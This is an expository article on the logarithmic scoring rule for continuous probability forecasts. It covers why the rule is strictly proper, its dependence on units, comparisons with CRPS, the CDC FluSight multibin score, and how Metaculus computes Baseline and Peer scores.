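# The log score for continuous forecasts on Metaculus and elsewhere

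## What the log of the density measures, and why honest reporting maximises it

The logarithmic score, or log score, grades a probability forecast by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the rule in his 1952 paper "Rational Decisions". According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, it now underlies every score on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Some questions there ask for a number or a date instead of a yes or no, and the rule needs a small change to grade those answers.

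### From probability to density

Suppose a forecaster expects tomorrow's noon temperature to be about 20 degrees and would not be surprised by a miss of a degree either way. Under a continuous forecast, the probability of any exact temperature, including exactly 20 degrees, is zero. If the score were the log of that probability, every forecaster would get minus infinity on every continuous question.

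Grading density solves this problem. A density is a probability per unit of the forecast quantity, here per degree. When the density is plotted against temperature, the area under the curve between two temperatures is the probability that the outcome falls between them, and the total area is 1. If the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of one degree, the curve's height at 20 is 0.399 per degree, and a strip 0.2 degrees wide around 20 holds a probability of about 0.399 × 0.2, or 8%.

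The log score is $\ln q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the height of the reported curve at the outcome $y$ and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. A bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree scores $\ln 0.399 = -0.92$ if the outcome is 20 degrees, and −2.92 if it is 22 degrees.

The log of the density measures how much probability the forecaster placed near the outcome. If $q$ is the forecast density and $y$ the outcome, a strip of small width $h$ around $y$ holds a probability of about $q(y)h$, whose logarithm is $\ln q(y) + \ln h$. The term $\ln h$ is the same for everyone who forecasts the question, so it cancels when their scores are compared. A forecaster who beats another by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, put twice as much probability near the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that the difference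 between two forecasters' total log scores is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the standard Bayesian measure of how strongly data favour one model over another. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence.

The log score can also be interpreted in terms of money. Roulston's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"* describes a casino that sets fair odds from its own forecast and a gambler who spreads a stake over all outcomes in proportion to the gambler's own probabilities. Each round multiplies the stake by the gambler's probability for what happened divided by the casino's. The log of that factor is the gambler's log score minus the casino's.

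The sign of the log score and the base of its logarithm vary between sources, but neither choice changes which forecast scores best. Gneiting and Raftery treat $\ln q(y)$ as a reward, so higher is better, and Metaculus does the same. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that most of the recent literature instead treats $-\ln q(y)$ as a penalty. Meteorologists call this penalty "ignorance". Roulston computes it in bits, using logarithms to base 2, so someone who gave a probability of 1/8 to the event that happened needed 3 more bits of information to be certain of it.

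### Why the best report is the belief

Let higher scores be better, let $p$ be the density that describes what the forecaster believes, and let $q$ be the density that the forecaster reports. Nobody knows $y$ in advance, so the forecaster can only work out an average score, weighting each possible outcome by the belief:

$$S(q;p)=\int p(y)\,\ln q(y)\,dy.$$

A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than $q=p$, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. A rule that gives everyone five points whatever they report is proper but not strictly proper, and it gives forecasters no incentive to report honestly.

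To see what a forecaster gives up by reporting $q$, subtract its expected score from the expected score of the honest report:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(y)\ln p(y)\,dy-\int p(y)\ln q(y)\,dy=\int p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. At some outcomes $q$ is higher than $p$, so the logarithm is negative and the misreport scores better than the truthful report. The proof must show that the other outcomes always outweigh these.

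It needs one fact: $\ln t \le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. The function $t-1-\ln t$ has slope $1-1/t$, so it falls until $t=1$ and rises afterwards, and its lowest value, at $t=1$, is 0. Now put $t=q(y)/p(y)$ and integrate over all the outcomes that the forecaster thinks possible, meaning those where $p(y)>0$:

$$-D(p\,\|\,q)=\int p\,\ln\frac{q}{p}\,dy\;\le\;\int p\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right)dy=\int q\,dy-\int p\,dy\;\le\;1-1=0.$$

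The last inequality holds because the total area under $q$ is 1, so the area over these outcomes is at most 1. Therefore $D$ is never negative, and no misreport has a higher expected score than the belief. $D$ equals zero only if the bound on the logarithm is exact at every outcome, which requires $q/p=1$ throughout. This makes the log score strictly proper. *The Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a set of McGill University course notes, instead uses Jensen's inequality to show that $D$ is never negative, and uses the bound on $\ln t$ to show when it equals zero.

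Two densities that differ only at isolated points assign the same probabilities, so they count as the same report. The honest report must have a finite expected score for the subtraction to make sense.

### Why the logarithm

Scoring forecasters on the density itself would be simpler than taking its log, but it would reward dishonest reports. Metaculus shows the problem in the yes-or-no case, using the question of whether a fair die will land on six. If the score is just the probability given to what happened, a forecaster who honestly reports 17% averages 0.72, while one who reports 5% averages 0.80. Under the log score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

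The temptation is worse with densities, because a density can grow without limit. If the score were the raw density, the forecaster who expects 20 degrees with a standard deviation of one would have an expected score of 0.282 from reporting the honest bell curve. A flat report between 19.5 and 20.5 has density 1 inside that interval and 0 outside it, so its expected score is the chance that the temperature lands inside, 0.383. Narrowing the interval to between 19.9 and 20.1 raises the expected score to 0.398. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a flat report beats the honest one whenever it extends less than $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 0.83, standard deviations to each side. Under the log score, all of these flat reports have an expected score of minus infinity, because the forecaster believes the temperature might fall outside the interval, where the report's density is 0.

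The logarithm removes the incentive to concentrate the report at the peak of the forecaster's belief. Let $p$ be the density the forecaster believes and $q$ the density they report. Under the raw-density rule, adding density at $y$ raises the expected score at a rate of $p(y)$. That rate is greatest at the peak of $p$, so moving probability there from elsewhere raises the expected score. Under the log score, the rate becomes $p(y)/q(y)$, because the slope of $\ln q$ is $1/q$. When the report equals the belief, this ratio is 1 everywhere, and moving probability from one place to another gains nothing.

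Conversely, suppose the score is a smooth function $f$ of the density at the outcome. Extra density at $y$ raises the expected score at the rate $p(y)f'(q(y))$, and for honest reporting to be best, this rate must be the same at every $y$ when $q=p$. So $f'(t)$ must be proportional to $1/t$, which makes $f$ a logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery credit the general result to José Bernardo, who showed in 1979 that every proper rule that is local, meaning that it depends on the forecast only at the outcome, is a multiple of the log score plus a term the forecaster cannot influence. Proper rules that depend on the whole forecast need not be logarithmic. The quadratic score, $2q(y)-\int q(x)^2dx$, uses the raw density and subtracts a penalty for concentration, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) doesn't use densities at all.

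### The cost of a forecast that is too narrow or too wide

For bell curves the loss has a short formula. Let the belief have standard deviation 1 and the report the same centre but standard deviation $s$. Measuring $y$ from the centre, the score is

$$\ln q(y)=-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi)-\ln s-\frac{y^2}{2s^2}.$$

The average of $y^2$ under the belief is 1, so the last term averages $-1/(2s^2)$. Subtracting the result from its value at $s=1$ leaves the expected loss:

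$$D=\ln s+\frac{1}{2s^2}-\frac12.$$

| Reported standard deviation $s$ | $\ln s$ | $1/(2s^2)$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.39 | 8.00 | 6.11 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Small errors in width barely lower the expected score, but large ones matter, and overconfidence is much worse than underconfidence. Halving the width lowers the score by 0.81 on average, and doubling it lowers the score by 0.32. A curve twice as wide is half as tall, so it loses 0.69 at the centre and recovers some of that when the outcome lands in the tails. A curve that is too wide loses at most $\ln s$ at any outcome. A curve half as wide gains 0.69 at the centre, but the penalty for a miss grows with the square of the distance, measured in reported standard deviations. An outcome two degrees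 from the centre is two standard deviations out on the honest curve and four on the narrow one, so the penalty rises from 2 to 8. Narrow curves also make an error in the centre more harmful. If the reported centre is off by $m$ degrees, the expected loss grows by $m^2/(2s^2)$, so a one-degree error adds 0.5 at the right width and 2 at half that width.

Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied this lopsidedness in general. They found that for normal, exponential and several other families of distributions, the log score penalises a forecast that is too wide less than one that is too narrow by the same factor. They saw the same pattern in real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths. CRPS instead favours the forecast that is too narrow. The log score penalises the two errors equally for the heavy-tailed Cauchy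 family, however, and penalises the wide forecast more for the inverse gamma family.

If $p$ already contains all of a forecaster's doubt, reporting a wider density to be safe lowers the expected score, as the proof shows. But $p$ should include doubt about the width itself. Someone who thinks the right standard deviation is either 0.5 or 2, with equal chances, has a $p$ that is the average of two bell curves. If they have to report a single bell curve, the best one has a standard deviation of 1.46, the square root of the average variance, which is well above the midpoint of 1.25.

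Buchweitz and colleagues write, however, that properness formally guarantees honest reporting only when the forecaster knows the distribution of the outcome for certain, which is rare. They also show that hedging can improve the score when that distribution shifts. I think the averaging argument resolves much of this problem for a forecaster who can assign probabilities to the possible distributions.

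It is less useful to a statistician who must choose one fitted model and has no such probabilities. For that person, the table is a fair reason to err towards a wider distribution.

A continuous log score can be positive because a density can exceed 1, whereas the log of a probability is never positive. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of 3.99 at its centre, so it can score at most 1.38. Each further tenfold narrowing adds 2.30 to the best possible score, so the score has no maximum unless the platform limits how sharp a forecast can be, as Metaculus does. The score has no minimum either, because a forecast with zero density at the outcome scores minus infinity. Defenders of that penalty say it makes forecasters consider every possibility, however remote. Critics find it arbitrary to assign tiny probabilities merely to escape an infinite loss.

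### What properness leaves open

Properness means that honest reporting maximises the expected score, but a different report can easily score higher on a single question. Suppose two people both expect a temperature of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of one degree, but one of them reports a standard deviation of half a degree. The overconfident report scores higher whenever the temperature lands within 0.68 degrees of 20, which happens 50.3% of the time. Over ten independent questions like this, the honest forecaster has the higher total about nine times in ten. This is why Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, compare forecasters by their average score over many cases.

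A proper scoring rule ranks the true distribution first, but properness does not determine the order of forecasters who miss it. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data.

Properness also doesn't give anyone a reason to take part. The proof compares one report with another, so it still holds if a constant is added to every score. The choice between reporting and staying silent, however, depends on that constant. If silence scored 0 and the raw log score were the only reward, the forecaster with the one-degree bell curve would expect −1.42 for an honest report and would do better to stay silent. In the same units, an honest bell curve has a positive expected score only if its standard deviation is below 0.24.

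Finally, the proof assumes that the forecaster wants the highest expected score, which may not be true in a contest that rewards only rank. Suppose two forecasters again share the one-degree belief, and a prize goes to whoever scores higher on one question. If one reports honestly and the other reports a standard deviation of 0.9 degrees, the second lowers their expected score by only 0.012 and wins 66% of the time. The narrower curve scores slightly higher on the many outcomes near the centre and much lower on the few in the tails, but the size of the gap doesn't affect who wins. Metaculus does base its tournament prizes on the size of forecasters' scores, but it still calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions.

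## How the score depends on units, and why it gives no credit for near misses

A density is a probability per unit, so the log score changes when the unit does. Suppose a forecaster predicts the date of an event with a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 3 years, and the event happens at its centre. The curve's height there is 0.399/3, or 0.133 per year, and the score is ln 0.133 = −2.02. A month around the centre holds about a twelfth as much probability as a year, so the height is 0.0111 per month and the score is −4.50. Per decade, the height is 1.33 and the score is +0.29. The same forecast can score above or below zero depending on the unit, so the sign alone is not evidence of skill.

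### Changing the unit or the axis

Let $y$ be the outcome on the original axis and $z=g(y)$ the same outcome on a new one, where $g$ is smooth and either always rises or always falls. A strip of small width $h$ around $y$ becomes a strip of width $|g'(y)|h$ around $z$. Both strips contain the same possible outcomes, so they must hold the same probability:

$$q_Z(z)\,|g'(y)|\,h=q_Y(y)\,h.$$

Cancelling $h$ and taking logs gives the rule for changing variables:

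$$\ln q_Z(z)=\ln q_Y(y)-\ln|g'(y)|.$$

Converting a forecast from years to months means $g(y)=12y$, so every score falls by ln 12, or 2.48. With a logarithmic axis, the change in score depends on the outcome. If $y$ is the number of years until the event and $z=\ln y$, then $g'(y)=1/y$ and the score rises by $\ln y$, which is 0.69 if the event happens in 2 years and 3.00 if it happens in 20.

The shift can depend on the outcome but not on the forecast, so the difference between two people's scores on the same question is the same on any axis. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) proves this for every smooth one-to-one transformation. The log score also remains proper. A forecaster's expected score changes by the average of $-\ln|g'(y)|$ under their belief, whatever they report, so the honest report still has the highest expected score.

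The choice of units can, however, affect comparisons between people who answered different questions. Suppose a second forecaster answers another date question in months, with a standard deviation of 6 months, and is also exactly right. They score −2.71, which is worse than the −2.02 of the 3-year curve, although their forecast is six times as sharp. Measured in years, they would have scored −0.23. If both people had answered both questions, the shifts would cancel and the gap between their totals would be the same in any units.

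### Subtracting a reference density

Du argues that a single score tells a user very little without another forecast to compare it with. One remedy is to choose a reference density $r$ and subtract its log score:

$$\ln q(y)-\ln r(y)=\ln\frac{q(y)}{r(y)}.$$

Changing the axis lowers the forecaster's log density and the reference's log density by the same $\ln|g'(y)|$, so their difference doesn't depend on the unit. That difference is the log of the ratio of the forecaster's probability near the outcome to the reference's. The score is still proper as long as the forecaster can't influence $r$.

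The choice of reference now matters a great deal. A flat density looks neutral, but a density that is flat on one axis is not flat on another. Suppose an event must happen between 1 and 100 years from now. A reference that is flat in years has a density of 1/99 per year throughout. A reference that is flat on a logarithmic axis gives the first ten years as much probability as the following ninety, and its density is $1/(y\ln 100)$ per year. The 3-year curve, again exactly right, scores as follows:

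| Outcome | Reference flat in years | Reference flat on a log axis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years from now | 2.58 | 1.81 |
| 50 years from now | 2.58 | 3.42 |

Against the logarithmic reference, predicting a distant date to within a few years scores much higher than predicting a near date equally precisely. Scores also depend on the reference's range. If the flat reference ran from 1 to 1,000 years, its density would be about a tenth as high, and both scores in the middle column would rise by 2.31 even if the forecasts stayed the same.

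The reference can also be a distribution of past outcomes or somebody else's forecast. Metaculus uses a flat density for its Baseline score and the other forecasters' predictions on the same question for its Peer score.

### Only the density at the outcome counts

Suppose the outcome is 0. One forecaster spread their probability evenly between 1 and 2, and another spread it evenly between 101 and 102. Both gave the outcome zero density, so both score minus infinity, although the first was far closer. A bell curve centered near the outcome scores better than an equally wide one centered further away, but only because its density is higher at the outcome.

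This property is called locality. Ehm and Gneiting (2012), in *Local Proper Scoring Rules of Order Two*, define a rule as local of order $k$ if it uses the density only through its value and its first $k$ derivatives at the outcome. The log score is local of order zero, because it uses no derivatives. Bernardo's theorem, which the previous section mentioned, concerns rules of this order. For a continuous quantity, a smooth rule that depends only on $y$ and $q(y)$ is strictly proper only if it has the form

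$$a\ln q(y)+b(y),$$

where $a$ is a positive constant and $b$ is any function of the outcome. A change of axis adds a term of exactly this $b(y)$ kind. The theorem does not carry over to yes-or-no questions. There, the probability of one answer fixes the probability of the other, so every rule is local.

Rules that also use derivatives can escape the theorem. The best-known example is the Hyvärinen score, a penalty for which lower is better:

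$$2\,\frac{q''(y)}{q(y)}-\left(\frac{q'(y)}{q(y)}\right)^2.$$

Here $q'$ is the slope of the density and $q''$ is how fast the slope changes, so the rule is local of order two. Ehm and Gneiting show that it is proper for a broad class of smooth densities that are positive everywhere and have thin tails, including normal and logistic curves and mixtures of them. Doubling $q$ everywhere leaves both ratios unchanged, so the score depends on the curve's shape at the outcome, not on its height.

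The Hyvärinen score can miss a serious error. Ehm and Gneiting adapt an example in which the density has one hump on each side of 0 and falls to zero between them. Moving probability from one hump to the other changes their heights but not the ratios between densities within each hump, so a forecaster could report 90% on the left while believing 10% without getting a worse score. The Hyvärinen score also gives no credit for near misses because, like the log score, it ignores the density away from the outcome.

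### A score that measures distance

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does take distance into account. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of $x$ or less. Then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $x$ and 0 otherwise. Each value of $x$ sets a yes-or-no question: will the outcome be at most $x$? The formula squares the gap between the forecast probability and the answer, then adds up the results for every $x$. This squared gap is the Brier score, a proper rule for yes-or-no questions, so an honest forecast has the best expected score at every threshold. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the guide to a software package, also gives an equivalent formula that is easier to calculate by hand:

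$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|.$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is their average distance from the outcome, and the second subtracts half their average distance from each other. Lower scores are better. If the forecast puts all its probability on a single value, the second term is zero and CRPS equals the absolute error. For the two flat forecasts above, CRPS is 1.33 and 101.33.

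CRPS has units too, but changing the unit multiplies the score instead of shifting it. The 3-year curve that was exactly right has a CRPS of 0.70 years, or 8.4 months.

The two rules can rank two forecasts in opposite orders. Suppose the outcome is 0. One forecast is split equally between two bell curves, centred on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other is a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10.

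| Forecast | Density at 0 | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between −2 and +2 | 0.00027 | −8.23 | 0.86 |
| Single wide curve | 0.0399 | −3.22 | 2.34 |

The wide curve placed about 150 times as much probability immediately around 0, so its log score is much better. But draws from it land 7.98 from the outcome on average, and subtracting half their average distance from each other, 5.64, leaves 2.34. Draws from the split forecast land about 2 from the outcome on average, and the same subtraction, here 1.14, leaves about 0.86.

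### The case for each rule

The split forecast gets a better CRPS if the outcome is 0, where it put almost no probability, than if the outcome is 2, the centre of one of its peaks (0.86 against 1.06). This happens because any forecast gets its best CRPS when the outcome falls on its median, however little probability it put there. Du bases much of the case against CRPS on examples like this.

Du calls a rule "implausible" if one forecast can have arbitrarily many times the density of another at the outcome and still score worse. CRPS fails this test, but the test assumes that a score ought to measure density at the outcome, which a supporter of CRPS would dispute. Du's examples are stronger evidence against the common claim that CRPS rewards probability placed near the outcome. The split forecast gave a 0.13% chance to values within half a unit of 0, and the wide curve gave them 4.0%. CRPS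 still ranked the split forecast first, because it gives credit for being a short distance from the outcome rather than for the amount of probability close to it.

In practice, however, the distance between forecast and outcome often matters. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasts of how many hospital beds a region will need. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, and the region turns out to need 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its tail is heavier. The second does better on the interval-based score the paper recommends, which approximates CRPS, with 87.8 against 103.9 (lower is better). A hospital that prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128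 under the second, which is still far too few but more useful.

The other main difference is how the two rules treat small probabilities. Suppose something happens that one forecaster gave a 1% chance and another gave 0.1%. The Brier score, from which CRPS is built, separates them by only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The log score separates them by 2.30, the same gap as between forecasts of 100% and 10%. The log score is therefore good for identifying people who dismiss rare events too readily, but a few surprises can dominate an average.

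Economists often report both rules. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) uses them to compare density forecasts of output, inflation and bond spreads in the US and the UK, with extra weight on the tails. For US output, the full model's cumulative log-score gain over a restricted version was 9.8 for the whole Great Inflation period and 1,108 during Covid-19, an average of 222 per quarter. With gains this uneven, an average over the whole sample mostly reflects a handful of quarters, though a model deserves some credit for coping with the pandemic.

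Bracher and colleagues found a similar effect among 26 influenza models. Two models with fairly accurate centres but much too thin tails did well on CRPS and exceptionally badly on the log score. All the rules agreed on the best three models, so the choice of rule mattered most for judging overconfidence.

CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too narrow less than the log score does. If the honest standard deviation is one degree, halving it raises the expected CRPS by 0.046 degrees and doubling it by 0.092. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) reports that CRPS penalizes errors towards more and less uncertainty equally. That result concerns pairs of forecasts that differ from the true density by equal and opposite amounts, and halving and doubling the width does not produce such a pair.

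The best scoring rule depends on how much harm a miss does. If the harm grows steadily with the size of the miss, as it roughly does for hospital beds, CRPS is closer to what the user cares about. Du accepts that rules other than the log score can suit practical problems such as stock control, but says that someone who knows the loss from each error can score forecasts by that loss directly. Bracher and colleagues concede that the log score may be more appropriate where a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

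### FluSight's attempt to reward near misses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run an influenza forecasting contest called FluSight since the 2013–14 season. For years its main target was the percentage of outpatient visits that involved flu-like symptoms. Teams submitted probabilities for bins rather than a density. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* describes the bins, which were 0.1 percentage points wide from 0 to 13%, with one large bin above that. The log of a bin's probability is the log score with the bin width as its unit, so halving the bin width would have lowered typical scores by about 0.69.

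FluSight introduced the log score in 2014–15 and soon modified it to give credit for near misses. In 2015–16, the score was the log of the total probability in the correct bin and the bins on either side, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*. In later seasons, the score counted five bins on each side for the outpatient percentage and one week on each side for the timing of the season. The organisers argued that this "multibin" score measured accuracy of practical significance. It was also less sensitive to later corrections in the data.

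However, the multibin score was not proper. In an example from *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019), a forecaster is sure that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely. An honest report has an expected score of −0.27, because the score counts the probability on only two of the three weeks if the peak comes in week 3 or 5. Claiming to be certain of week 4 scores 0, the maximum, in all three cases. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance, but the report with the best expected score gives it no chance and puts about 91% on week 3.

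Bracher explains the problem by showing that the multibin score equals the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. The blurring spreads each bin's probability evenly over itself and its neighbours. Since the ordinary log score is proper, forecasters want the *blurred* forecast to match their belief, so they should submit a forecast sharper than what they believe. Blurring would be legitimate if the recorded figure were off by a random number of bins, because the blurred forecast would then be an honest forecast of that figure. Du suggests handling measurement error similarly, but with the error's actual distribution.

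To see whether this mattered in practice, Bracher took the forecasts a Los Alamos team submitted in 2016–17 and altered them to exploit the rule. The average score improved on all seven targets. For the outpatient percentage one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, although the altered forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them. Bracher strongly doubts that any team cheated on purpose, but teams routinely tune their models to the contest's score, which could produce the same distortion without anyone noticing.

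From 2019–20, FluSight counted only the correct bin and set any score below −10 to −10. Bracher and colleagues point out that this floor also makes the score improper, since a forecaster loses nothing by cutting a tiny probability to zero. The incentive to misreport is much weaker than under the multibin score because it affects only bins with a probability of roughly 1 in 10,000 or less.

The pandemic then changed when people went to the doctor, which made the outpatient figures harder to interpret. In 2021–22 FluSight switched to forecasting weekly hospital admissions (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*). Its evaluations now use the weighted interval score, which needs only a median and a set of prediction intervals. For each interval, the score adds the width to a penalty proportional to how far outside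 the interval the outcome fell. It then combines these sums with the absolute error of the median. With many evenly spaced intervals, the result is close to CRPS.

The weighted interval score is proper and gives credit for near misses, which the multibin score was meant to do. Bracher and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the 2016–17 models similarly. The log score would be hard to use with interval forecasts, because an analyst would have to invent the tails beyond the widest interval. With a 98% interval and more than 50 states and territories, even a perfect model would have about one outcome a week outside that interval. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) still uses the weighted interval score for forecasts through the 2024–25 season.

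### CRPS rankings can change with the axis

Switching from years to months multiplies everyone's CRPS by 12, so it can't change who wins a question. But a nonlinear transformation, such as taking logarithms, can change the winner. Suppose two people make single-value forecasts of 4 and 17 years for an event that happens after 10 years. Their errors are 6 and 7 years, so the first person wins. On a logarithmic axis, their errors are 0.92 and 0.53, so the second person wins.

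Du gives an example with full distributions. Wind power depends on the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of one can be converted into a forecast of the other. For two particular forecasts and any wind speed between 11.5 and 11.9, CRPS ranks one forecast higher when calculated on speed and the other higher when calculated on power. CRPS is proper for both quantities, so an honest forecaster has nothing to gain by changing their report, and the choice of quantity affects only how imperfect forecasts are ranked.

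The same thing happened when Mathis and colleagues rescored real forecasts from FluSight on the logarithm of hospital admissions. Rescoring left the same five models at the top in each season, though their order changed slightly in 2022–23. The effect was much larger further down the table. One model from Johns Hopkins came last in 2022–23 on the original counts, with an error 1.88 times that of a simple baseline, but on the log scale its error was only 0.82 times the baseline's.

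CRPS on raw counts gives most weight to large states and busy weeks, while CRPS on log counts gives a miss of 50% about the same weight everywhere. Bracher and colleagues defend the raw scale, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That is a reasonable view for public health, but anyone who uses CRPS has to choose a scale, which isn't necessary when comparing log scores on the same questions.

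### Why Metaculus kept a local score

Metaculus considered both kinds of rule when it redesigned its scores in 2023. It noted that a score based on the whole distribution rewards forecasts close to the outcome but is also more complex. In its user survey, many people found such scores unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks, like the split forecast above. Many also found it counterintuitive that a local score gives no credit for being close. Metaculus had hoped the survey would show a strong preference, but the results were "fairly split", and it kept the local score it had always used.

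Metaculus also said it prefers the log score to the Brier score because one of its main goals is to forecast consequential tail events, and the log score is more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%. The same reasoning favours the log score over CRPS, which adds up Brier scores. This is a better argument than the survey because it is based on the site's purpose, but using the log score means accepting that one very bad miss can outweigh many good forecasts.

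## How Metaculus turns the log score into Baseline and Peer scores

Every Metaculus question about a number or date has a question range, the interval over which the site collects a density. Take a question whose answer must lie between 0 and 100. A forecaster submits a normal distribution centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the answer is 52.

### From the question range to a scored density

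Metaculus rescales the range to an axis of length 1, so the outcome becomes 0.52 and the standard deviation becomes 0.05. The density at the outcome rises from 0.0737 per original unit to 7.37. A flat forecast over the whole range has a density of 1, so this forecaster put about seven times as much probability near the outcome as a flat forecast would. Some questions use a logarithmic axis, according to SkillsCat's *Metaculus API*, a guide for programmers. For those questions, a flat forecast is one that is flat on the logarithmic axis.

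Metaculus receives a forecast as 201 cumulative probabilities at evenly spaced points, which divide the axis into 200 steps. The density in a step is its probability multiplied by 200. Each step must have a probability of at least 0.00005, so the density never falls below 0.01. The *Scores FAQ* describes this floor as a uniform layer of height 0.01 that the site adds to every density, and gives a maximum density of about 35. The Metaculus instructions for submitting forecasts by software allow a probability of up to 0.2 in a step, a density of 40, but the best and worst scores in the FAQ match a cap of 35.

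Each end of the range is either closed or open. Outcomes can fall beyond an open end, and forecasters must put at least 0.1% probability there. Metaculus collects no density outside the range, so it scores such an outcome as it would a yes-or-no question, using the total probability the forecaster put beyond that end. If the upper end at 100 were open and a forecaster had put 20% above it, the log score would be ln 0.2, or −1.61, whether the outcome was 101 or 10,000.

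Discrete questions, which allow only a limited set of numbers as answers, use the probability of the correct answer instead of a density. The minimum probability for each answer is 0.01 divided by the number of possible answers in the range.

### Whether the floor and cap keep the rule proper

The proof that the log score is strictly proper assumes that forecasters can report any density, but Metaculus accepts only densities between the floor and the cap. If a forecaster's belief stays within those limits everywhere, the proof still works, because the forecaster can report it honestly and every other permitted report has a lower expected score. The one qualification is that the site can't distinguish beliefs that differ only inside a single step.

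A forecaster whose believed density goes below the floor or above the cap can't report it exactly. The best permitted report is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the belief. It equals the believed density multiplied by a constant, with values below the floor raised to the floor and values above the cap lowered to the cap. The constant makes the total probability 1 after these adjustments.

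Most sharp beliefs have a density below the floor somewhere. The bell curve in the example drops below 0.01 about 18 units from its centre. If the software enforces the floor by mixing 99% of the honest curve with 1% of a flat one, the mixture has at least 99% of the honest density everywhere, so the forecaster loses at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, in log score at any outcome. That is half a point on the Baseline scale. A forecaster who knows about the flat layer could enter a slightly sharper curve to offset it, so the rule is not exactly proper for the curve they enter, but they could expect to gain at most that half point.

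The cap affects fewer people but lowers their scores by more. A bell curve reaches a density of 35 when its standard deviation is 1.1% of the range. Someone who knows the answer on the 0–100 question to within a standard deviation of 0.5 would expect a Baseline score of about +194 without the cap, but at most about +177 with it.

### The Baseline score

The Baseline score compares the forecast with a flat one. If $q(y)$ is the density at the outcome on the rescaled axis, then for an outcome inside the range

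$$\text{Baseline}=100\times\frac{\ln q(y)-\ln b}{2}.$$

The reference density $b$ is 1 if both ends of the range are closed. The flat reference puts 5% of its probability beyond each open end, so $b$ is 0.95 with one open end and 0.9 with two.

The example forecast scores 100 × ln 7.37 / 2, or about +100. The uniform layer lowers this by less than half a point. If the outcome had been 70, four standard deviations from the centre, the layer would have raised the score from −296 to −218.

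If the question's author had instead chosen a closed range of length 400, the same forecast would have four times the density on the rescaled axis, 29.5, and would score about +169. The extra 69 points come entirely from the wider range. They are a fair reward if that range reflects how uncertain a sensible person would have been at the start, but an absurdly wide range gives everyone extra points.

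On yes-or-no questions, the Baseline score divides by ln 2 instead of the 2 used for continuous questions, so that a perfect forecast scores +100. A 50% forecast scores 0. Metaculus chose the 2 empirically to give both types of question roughly the same average score, which was +13 for each as of November 2023. Doubling the probability on the right answer adds 100 points on a yes-or-no question, while doubling the density at the outcome adds 35 on a continuous one.

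Subtracting the flat reference also gives people a reason to take part. Metaculus gives 0 to anyone who doesn't forecast. With a closed range and a belief within the limits, the expected Baseline score of an honest forecast is 50 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the flat density. This divergence is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise, so anyone whose belief isn't flat expects to gain by forecasting.

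### The Peer score

The Peer score replaces the flat reference with the other people who forecast the question. It takes the forecaster's log score, subtracts the average log score of everyone else, and rescales the difference. For a continuous question with $N$ other forecasters,

$$\text{Peer}=\frac{100}{2}\left(\ln q(y)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ln q_j(y)\right).$$

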